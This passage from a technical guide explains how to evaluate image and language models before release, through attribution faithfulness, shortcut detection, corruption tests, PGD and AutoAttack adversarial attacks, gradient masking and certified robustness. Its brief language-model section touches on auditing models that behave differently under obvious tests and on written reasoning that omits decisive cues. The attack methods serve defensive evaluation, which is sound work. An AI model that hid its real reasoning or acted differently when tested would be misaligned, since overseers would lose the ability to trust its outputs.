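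The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the full score of 0.9 and the starting score of 0.2. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. Another property, consistency, is useful for comparing versions of a model. If the ruler raises the new model's score by at least as much as it raised the old one's, whatever else is in the picture, the ruler's attribution cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that explain a score as a sum of separate contributions, only Shapley values have both properties and give nothing to a missing feature.

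A Shapley value still doesn't separate a feature's own effect from its joint effects with other features. Alone, the ruler adds 0.4 and the lesion 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present. The formula gives half of that joint effect to each, so the ruler's value of 0.5 doesn't show how much it would add by itself.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because $n$ features form $2^n$ groups. A photograph divided into 20 regions has more than a million groups. KernelSHAP therefore scores a sample of them and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression, so its results vary a little with the random seed.

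Removing features causes more trouble than computing time does, because a classifier cannot take a photograph with missing pixels. The tool has to fill the gap, for instance with the average of the neighbouring pixels or with pixels from other photographs, and it usually treats the features as independent of one another. If doctors mostly measure large lesions, rulers and large lesions tend to appear together, and the tool will score combinations that the model rarely saw in training. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that SHAP is likely to misrepresent a model's decision process when features are correlated. They work for the train manufacturer Alstom, and for safety-related systems they trust only models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. That advice is hard to follow for photographs, where a readable model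 would probably be much less accurate.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the score can serve as an attribution, but it can miss an important feature when the score has levelled off. If the ruler has already raised the score to its maximum, making the ruler slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so the gradient for the ruler is zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients along a path. They start at a baseline image $x'$, often a completely black one, and move in a straight line to the photograph $x$. For pixel $i$ and a model $F$, the attribution is

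$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These attributions also sum to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score. In practice, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per photograph, which makes it fast enough to use after every training run.

The factor $(x_i-x_i')$ is zero for a black pixel when the baseline is black, so the pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the model does with it. In pictures of skin, this affects dark lesions and black ruler lines. The team should repeat the calculation with another baseline, such as an even skin tone.

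Two well-founded methods can also give different answers when neither is in error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the input of 1, because that input limits the output all along the path from the baseline. A Shapley calculation assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

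### Four numbers a pipeline can track

Nobody will read thousands of attribution maps after every training run, so the pipeline has to reduce them to numbers. The hypothetical team picks 200 photographs and uses the same photographs, attribution method, settings and random seed each time. It divides each photograph into about 50 regions of similar neighbouring pixels. The team restricts access to the maps because explanations can leak information about training data.

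For the first number, an annotator outlines the area $R$ that the model may legitimately use, which is the lesion and a rim of skin around it. The pipeline then computes the share of attribution outside that area:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\notin R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

In the two-feature case, this share is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or 71%. It is hard to judge without knowing the size of the outlined area. If the outline covers 30% of a photograph, attribution spread evenly over the picture would put 70% outside it. Surroundings can also be relevant, as Sundararajan and colleagues note about a butterfly photographed on a leaf, so a dermatologist should decide how wide the rim is.

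The pipeline can also measure how far attributions changed between versions. It computes attribution maps for A and B on the same photographs, takes the five regions with the largest attributions from each map and calculates the fraction they share. Two shared regions give an overlap of 0.4. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call this measure feature agreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and use it to compare attribution methods, but it works equally well for comparing models. To interpret the overlap, the team needs to know how much two copies of A differ when only the training seed changes. If such copies share 0.7 of their top regions on average, an overlap of 0.4 between A and B is a real change. The change may be welcome, because B could have stopped using a cue that A relied on.

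Checking that attributions stay stable under small input changes takes more computing. The pipeline alters each photograph so slightly that the model's score hardly changes, for example by brightening it by 1% or shifting it by one pixel. It then computes the attributions again, realigns the new map if the photograph was shifted, and calculates the rank correlation between the old and new maps, which is 1 if the regions keep the same order. Methods that sample, such as KernelSHAP, first need a second run on the unaltered photograph with a different seed, to show how much of the variation comes from sampling. A low correlation may come from the attribution method or from the model.

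The last number is faithfulness, which measures how far an explanation matches what the model actually computes. The usual test deletes the top-ranked features:

1. Rank the regions by attribution.
2. Replace the top region with a neutral filling, record the score, and continue down the ranking until nothing is left.
3. Plot the score against the share of regions removed and compute the area under the curve. A small area means that the score fell quickly.
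4. Repeat with regions in random order and take the difference.

In the two-feature case, deleting the ruler first lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.2, which gives an area of 0.425. Deleting the lesion first lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.2, which gives an area of 0.575. A random order averages 0.5, so the Shapley ranking, which puts the ruler first, is better than random by 0.075, since a smaller area is better.

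An insertion test reverses the deletion test, starting from an empty image and adding the top-ranked regions first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. Its evaluation used 1,000 images for this score but 100 for two slower tests, one of how maps respond to noise in the model and one of robustness. Using fewer images for slower tests is a sensible way for a pipeline to save time too.

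*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a test. It compares attribution order with random order on 30 sales series and finds a mean gap of 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion. The difference was statistically significant for both tests on all five random seeds. Beating random order is a weak test, though, because an attribution method can do so while ranking many features wrongly.

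### Why one faithfulness score is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues questioned deletion tests in 2017. A photograph with parts blanked out looks unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may drop because the picture is strange rather than because an important feature is missing. In a skin photograph, a black patch may look like a dark lesion and raise the score for "suspicious".

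Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the filling matters. They computed maps for a standard image classifier with more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, then repeated the deletion test with fillings such as noise, a single colour, or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the filling. They also proved that this happens for a simple linear model, where integrated gradients are among the best methods if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but plain gradients are best if it adds uniform noise. A team could therefore choose the filling that favours its preferred method.

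Insertion scores were much steadier across 11 fillings, but this was because about 80% of the score came from images far outside what the model had learned to handle. Maps therefore scored well mostly by quickly making the picture look normal again. None of the common fillings both removed the information and left a natural-looking image. Picard and colleagues propose generating a filling for each model, which reduces this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

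Fillings are not the only problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the score is maintained when only the features named in the explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether the score falls when those features are removed.

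Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to a photograph containing a lesion, a ruler and an ink mark. The lesion alone scores 0.3. The ruler alone scores 0.7, and so do the ruler and ink together. Removing only the ruler leaves the score at 0.9, because the model uses the ink instead. The ruler is the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only the ruler lowers the score by 0.2, while keeping only the lesion lowers it by 0.6. The lesion is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.2, while removing the ruler doesn't change the score.

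Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which comparisons to make and how to combine them, and that people have to justify these choices by what the explanation is for. The team worries that a ruler alone might produce a verdict of "suspicious", so sufficiency fits its purpose. A comprehensiveness test would have missed the problem, because the model could still use a second shortcut.

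Given these results, a requirement such as "faithfulness above 0.8" means little unless it names the measure and the filling. A team can still use the test to compare versions if it runs it with at least two fillings. If version B looks better than version A with one filling and worse with the other, the test has not shown which version is better.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when a model loses what it has learned. In their main experiment, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. If a map describes what the model learned, it should look completely different once all the weights are random.

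Another test used networks trained on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new images. Their maps should also differ from those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, passed both tests. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using any model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once.

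The result for integrated gradients is relevant to the share of attribution outside the lesion because that share ignores signs, so the hypothetical team should apply the randomisation test to it. Suppose 58% of version B's attribution falls outside the permitted area. The team scrambles B's weights, repeats the check and gets 56%. The 58% then depends more on the photographs than on version B, and the team should not use it. The team needs to run this test only when it changes the attribution method or the network's architecture.

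*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task, so a method that fails on one task may still be useful on another. Guided BackProp passed on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, because it highlighted the right object. In ordinary photographs, the main object dominates, so an edge map and a good explanation can look alike. The team should run the test on its own photographs instead of relying on a published list of good methods.

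### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets to find out how often this happens.

On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP both score whole regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, score single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. Single pixels carry little meaning, which is a good reason for the pipeline to sum attributions by region before comparing methods.

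They then showed about 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of explanations that differed to varying degrees and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. This is a small study of one seven-feature dataset, but the same habit could mislead a release review. Somebody who wants version B released can look at six maps and present the one that highlights the lesion, so the team should name its method before it sees the results.

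*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a different remedy, training the model so that explanation methods agree on it. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation in the pipeline. But if a team trains for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

People's judgements do not establish which attribution method is best either. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people photographs of angry and happy faces with only 5% to 60% of the pixels visible. An attribution method chose which pixels to reveal, and the participants named the emotion. They did best with Guided BackProp, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then plain gradients. When the classifier received the same masked images, no method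 was consistently best.

The method that helped people most was the one that failed the 2018 sanity checks. This can happen because outlines help people recognise a face whether or not the model uses them. The experiment measured how well people could recognise an emotion from the chosen pixels, and a map could score well on that without revealing a fault in the model. The experiment also covered only three methods, so it cannot establish how human and automated measures relate in general. Still, it is a good reason not to replace a dermatologist's review with a faithfulness score, and not to treat her approval of the maps as proof that they show what the model relies on.

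### Can these checks find a shortcut nobody suspects?

Published examples of explanations exposing a shortcut are persuasive, but most come from cases where somebody found one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts themselves, so they knew the right answer. In one task, a model estimates a child's age group from a hand X-ray, and they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They also tried stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

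The test for whether a model had learned the shortcut was to add the tag to images from other classes and count how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. Models that switched in more than 85% of cases counted as relying on the shortcut, and those below 10% counted as normal.

They then compared attribution maps using a similarity score on which unrelated images get almost 0 and identical ones get 1. For the tag, the results across four gradient-based methods were:

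| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it (first row), but they also highlighted it for models that did not (second row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A team using such maps would raise many false alarms.

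The last row simulates a team that doesn't know about the shortcut and happens to look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no useful warning there. The scores alone do not quite prove this, because most are low, meaning the two models' maps did differ. But any two separately trained models differ somewhat, and a team with only one model has nothing to compare it with. None of the methods worked well for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

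They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for the model with a shortcut was 4. With attribution maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject a defective model. The lowest median, 2, came from people who had been warned and used a concept-based method, which measures how much a prediction depends on a feature that the user names in advance.

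*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut to measure how much information the explanations carry about it. This can show that the information is present, but a release team usually has a single candidate model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

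Measuring the share of attribution outside the lesion partly solves this problem, because the team only has to specify which part of the image the model should use, without guessing what the shortcut is. This works only for shortcuts outside the lesion's outline. A yellowish tint from one clinic's lamps also covers the lesion, so the measure would not reveal it. The 200 photographs must also include some with the shortcut, so the team should draw them from every clinic and camera.

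If the number rises, the team should test the suspected shortcut directly. It can use the method that Adebayo and colleagues used to confirm their planted shortcuts. Suppose the team takes 400 photographs without a ruler that version B classifies as benign, and pastes a ruler into each. If 120 of them become "suspicious", adding the ruler changes the classification in 30% of cases. To check whether pasting in any object has the same effect, the team also pastes a plain white strip of the same size into each original photograph, and only eight classifications change. The coloured map suggested testing the ruler, but the result of this test is much harder to dispute, and the test needs only the model's outputs.

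### Language models

For a language model, the features are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attribution and deletion work as before, but the scores may not be comparable with those for images. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deletes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the model's answer flips, instead of how far the probability falls. With that measure, a larger area under the deletion curve is better, the reverse of the usual test. A pipeline that collects results from several tools therefore has to store whether a higher or lower score is better for each measure.

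An auditor with access to the weights can also examine activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing a prompt. Single activations rarely correspond to anything people can name, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. An auditor could compare which features are active for two sets of prompts, such as ordinary requests and obvious tests. This comparison shows only that a feature accompanies a behaviour, so the auditor could then suppress the feature to see whether the behaviour changes.

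Attribution over such features is still unreliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 100 pairs of texts that differed by one known edit. It measured how often SHAP ranked a feature affected by the edit above an unaffected one, so guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.52 when it removed something. An auditor who relied on these rankings could therefore find some influences fairly well and miss others.

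Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to read and may reveal a fault directly, for example if the model writes that it is following a note in the patient's file. But the text is itself a model output and can leave out things that affected the answer.

A team can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a cue to the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort referral letters by urgency. The team adds the line "the patient's family thinks this is harmless" to 100 letters, and the model's answer changes for 40 of them. If the written reasoning mentions the line in only ten of those 40 cases, it left out a decisive influence in the other 30. A problem mentioned in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but finding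 none is only weak evidence that the model has no problem. Further training can change how much the reasoning reveals, so the team has to repeat the test for each new version.

Automated scoring of such explanations has the same weakness as deletion scores for images. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to explanations that four language models wrote for a set of common-sense questions. On average, the measures gave opposite results on 48% of the samples, and in about two thirds of those cases the explanation passed the first measure but failed the second. If a gate used only one of them, the choice of measure would decide the outcome for nearly half of the explanations.

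## Robustness checks: what happens when inputs change

The hypothetical team was already running a robustness check when it pasted rulers into photographs and counted the changed classifications. The result of such a check holds only for the changes tested, so *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) separates natural changes, such as noise or poor light, from deliberate attempts to make a model fail. It counts data unlike the training data among the natural changes, but a pipeline has to test some of this data differently. For example, neither "benign" nor "suspicious" is the right label for a photograph of a rash, so the team can't measure the model's accuracy on it.

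| Kind of change | What the team varies | By how much | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disturbance | Blur, darkness, camera noise, compression | Up to the worst that the clinics' cameras produce | Accuracy at each strength |
| Input from outside the intended domain | The subject of the picture | From a rash to a photograph of a carpet | Share of such pictures refused, and share of proper photographs refused by mistake |
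| Deliberate attack | Every pixel, in the most harmful direction | Up to a fixed limit | Accuracy after a search for the worst change |

### Ordinary disturbances

A corruption suite is a fixed set of simulated disturbances, each at several strengths. The pipeline applies every disturbance to every test photograph and counts the model's correct answers. Owotogbe and colleagues give noise, blur, fog and lighting changes as examples. Fog doesn't occur in a clinic, so the team would replace it with something that does, such as glare from the flash.

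These are the invented results for blur, out of 5,000 photographs:

| Blur radius in pixels | Version A correct | Version B correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,550 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 4,520 | 4,560 |
| 2 | 4,470 | 4,480 |
| 4 | 4,290 | 4,150 |

Version B is ahead up to a blur radius of 2 pixels, but at 4 pixels it is 2.8 percentage points behind. Averaging the three blurred results shrinks that gap to 0.6 points, so the team should store the result for each blur strength separately. It should also count the suspicious lesions that each version misses, because blur softens the ragged edges that make a lesion look suspicious, and calling a suspicious lesion benign is more dangerous than the reverse.

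The strength of a blur also depends on where in the pipeline it is applied. If the pipeline shrinks a photograph from 3,000 pixels wide to 300, a 4-pixel blur applied beforehand becomes a 0.4-pixel blur, and the model passes a test that hardly changed its input.

Simulated disturbances may not resemble real ones. The tool DeepTest, for example, changes the contrast, scale and sharpness of images, but Marijan and Gotlieb report that its images were not realistic enough for testing real-world systems. To check the simulation, the team could photograph the same 100 lesions with every clinic's camera and compare the results. The suite would still cover only disturbances that somebody thought of, and Bayram and Ahmed point out that people usually don't anticipate the corruption in real data.

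### Changes that must not alter the answer

Turning a photograph by 90 degrees does not change the diagnosis, so it should not change the classification. The property-based testing that can check an adapter's code can also check a model against such a rule. For a model $f$ and a harmless change $T$, the rule is

$$f(T(x))=f(x)$$

Software testers call this metamorphic testing. It needs no labels, so the team can run it on photographs that no dermatologist has examined. Suppose the team rotates 2,000 of these photographs and version B changes its answer on 84 of them. Each lesion has one true diagnosis and the classifier has only two classes, so exactly one of the two answers must be wrong in each of the 84 cases. However, a model that calls every lesion benign never changes its answer, so the test cannot replace an accuracy check.

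People have to justify each rule. Mirroring a photograph is harmless, but shifting its colours may not be, since colour matters for the diagnosis. Marijan and Gotlieb say that writing such rules is laborious when a model accepts a wide range of inputs.

They also describe differential testing, in which testers give the same inputs to several systems built for the same purpose and investigate any disagreement. Version A can serve as the second system here. But separate systems may share an error. A and B learned from mostly the same photographs, so if both rely on the ruler, their outputs will match and the test won't reveal the error.

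### Photographs the model was never meant to judge

The classifier's two probabilities always add up to one, so it can label a photo of a carpet benign with 97% confidence. An out-of-domain detector lets the system refuse the photo and pass it to a person instead. The simplest detector refuses a photo when the higher probability falls below a threshold. Others measure how far the network's internal activations for a photo are from those for the training data, which also works when the classifier gives a wrong label a high probability.

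To test a detector, the team first sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of proper lesion photographs, then submits pictures it should refuse. Suppose the detector refuses 470 of 500 pictures unrelated to skin (94%), but only 190 of 500 pictures of rashes and burns (38%). The lower figure matters more because clinic staff are far more likely to upload a picture of a rash than one unrelated to skin. The combined figure of 66% mainly reflects how many pictures of each kind the team included. The test should also use kinds of pictures that the team did not use to build the detector, or the team will overestimate how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

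Refusals also raise accuracy on the remaining photographs, because detectors tend to refuse the difficult ones. If version B refuses 10% and version A refuses 5%, B may look better only because it skipped more of the difficult photographs. The team should compare the two at the same refusal rate.

### Searching for the worst change

A model with three input features is enough to show how much more harm a chosen change does than a random one.

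Suppose a linear classifier multiplies its features by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and adds up the results. For one input, the total is 0.08 above the point where the decision changes. This distance is the margin. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1:

- Lowering the first feature by 0.1 cuts the margin by 0.05.
- Raising the second by 0.1 cuts it by 0.03.
- Lowering the third by 0.1 cuts it by 0.02.

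Together these changes cut the margin by 0.1, from 0.08 to −0.02, and the decision flips. In general, changing each feature by up to $\epsilon$ can cut the margin by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 1.0 here, so the certified limit is 0.08, and the decision cannot flip if every feature changes by less than that.

A noise test would probably miss this. If the three changes are random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, only about one combination in 180 flips the decision. The difference between the effects of random and chosen changes grows with the number of features. In a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, the effects of random changes largely cancel out, while those of chosen changes add up.

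The limit also depends on how the team measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary geometric length of the whole change. For $\ell_2$, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the limit as the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that is $0.08/0.616$, or about 0.13.

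A neural network has no fixed weights for its input features, but its gradient plays a similar role near a given photograph. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack that follows the gradient in small steps, projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\bigl(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\bigr)$$

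Here $x^t$ is the photograph after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct class, and $L$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back within the set $\mathcal S$ of permitted changes around the original. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$.

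A search like this can get stuck at a harmful change that is not the worst one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They concluded that other attacks using gradients would probably not do much better, though they could not rule out rare points with higher losses. They ran these experiments on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

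The pipeline records robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that the model classifies correctly even after the attack.

### How an attack makes a weak model look safe

Whenever an attack on a photograph fails, the result counts in the model's favour, even if the attack was badly set up. Marijan and Gotlieb stress that failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

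With the linear classifier, for example, PGD in steps of 0.02 needs five steps to reach the permitted limit of 0.1 and flip the decision. If somebody sets it to three steps to save time, the margin is still 0.02 and the check records the input as robust. The model would also pass with a limit of 0.05, and that result would be correct but useless if attackers can make changes of 0.1.

Hidden gradients are harder to notice. Suppose version B's adapter rounds pixel values to whole numbers before passing them to the model. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. The model is no safer, because an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

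In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some of these used steps without a usable gradient, others added randomness, and others ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. When a step had no usable gradient, the researchers ran the real model forwards but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

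The attacks completely broke six of the seven defences with hidden gradients and partly broke the other. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them, although some of these figures leave out additional training that the defence's inventors had proposed. One of the two defences without hidden gradients was adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to their own figure of 46%.

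A model's gradients can be hidden without any such defence. Suppose version B's raw score for "benign" is 2 higher than its score for "suspicious". Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decisions, but it reduces the probability of "suspicious" to about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero, and the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, also becomes zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed this with a published CIFAR-10 model. PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant.

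"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" found that extra steps in a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack help little when the step size is wrong, because the loss soon stops rising. The paper's version of PGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. The paper combines two forms of this attack with two existing ones, FAB and Square Attack, in a set called AutoAttack. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, so hidden gradients do not affect it.

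Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was more than ten points lower. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

The hypothetical team cannot run AutoAttack unchanged because its classifier has only two classes. One of AutoAttack's losses divides by the gap between the highest score and the third- and fourth-highest scores, which do not exist here. The team can replace that loss with the plain difference between its two scores. If the adapter silently skips the loss instead, the weaker test will still be recorded as "AutoAttack".

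Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a failing attack, and a pipeline can test for all of them:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack that uses only outputs does better than one with full access.
- The attack still fails on some inputs when there is no limit on the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger limit does not lead to more successful attacks.

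The test without a limit is easy to run and lets the attack set every pixel to any value. The attack can then turn any photograph into a different one, so robust accuracy should be zero. If version B still scores 31%, the attack is broken and the team should discard the attack's other results.

### What has changed since 2020

AutoAttack is still the usual robustness test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images.

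*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the leaderboard's 186 models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% after the attack, which may change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. The attack therefore causes errors on about a fifth of the images the model would otherwise get right. The average accuracy after the attack for the 98 models in that category is 53.44%. The newest of them date from 2024, so the list may not include the best current methods. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which matters when the team weighs one property against another.

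These limits are conventions for comparing models. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the limit is 4 out of 255. The skin-lesion team should base its own limit on how someone could alter a photograph before it reaches the model, and why they would. For example, a patient who wants an earlier appointment might visibly edit the photograph, which a test of invisible pixel changes would not cover.

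Recent work has raised doubts about how far to trust a fixed set of attacks. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, collects several later cases:

- TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under certain training settings.
- Defences that clean images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) collapsed when attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.
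- An attack designed for a different gradient problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.
- In a test of 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

This is one researcher's summary of other people's work, and it is not always exact. The researcher writes that AutoAttack exposed overestimates of more than ten points "in most cases", while Croce and Hein counted such overestimates in 13 of more than 50 models. Still, the examples are a good reason to adapt at least one attack to the model instead of relying only on a standard set.

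Two implementations of the same attack may also differ in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) introduces AttackBench, which ranks implementations by how reliably they find small input changes that fool the model within a fixed number of queries. A team can consult the AttackBench leaderboard before choosing a library.

The choice of test images also affects how models rank. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranked ImageNet models on random samples of 10,000 images and compared these rankings with the one from all 50,000. The correlation was 0.907 on average, so some models changed places. The invented team attacks only 500 photographs after each training run. If version B gets 60% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the team needs the longer test before release to compare versions with similar scores.

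### Certified robustness

A short calculation gave a limit that no attack on the linear classifier can beat. Exact methods for neural networks exist, but Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. For larger networks, they used randomised smoothing, which other researchers had proposed as a defence, and proved the first tight guarantee for it. A guarantee is tight if no larger one could be proved from the same information about the model.

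The method makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each and lets the original model $f$ classify them all. The most frequent answer is the output of a new, smoothed classifier $g$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\bigr),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. A small change to the photograph only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If a large majority of the cloud is classified as benign, a small shift cannot turn that majority into a minority. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. The guarantee is that $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ length below

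$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, this simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose the team adds noise with $\sigma=0.25$ to 1,000 copies of a photograph whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the model classifies 930 of them as benign. Because 93% is only an estimate of how often the model would classify noisy copies as benign, the team calculates a lower bound of about 0.90 with 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then $0.25\times1.28$, or 0.32. Even if the model classified all 1,000 copies as benign, the bound would be only 0.993 and the radius about 0.62, so certifying a larger radius at this noise level would require more copies.

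On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a model with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy was 44%. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

A radius of 0.32 excludes some changes that are too small to see. Brightening every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by one level out of 255 is invisible, but the change has a length of about 1.5, nearly five times the radius. The certificate therefore cannot replace a test of dim light or blur. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. If the team certifies $g$ but releases the original model because 1,000 predictions per photograph are too slow, the clinics get no guarantee.

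Certification software can have faults too. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Wording, format and language

For a language model, the equivalent of an ordinary disturbance is a change to the input that keeps its meaning, such as rewording the instruction, rearranging the layout or translating the text. Checking the model against such changes is a property-based test. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to confirm that the meaning is the same.

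Suppose the hospital that sorts referral letters into three levels of urgency tests its model on 300 letters, with these invented results:

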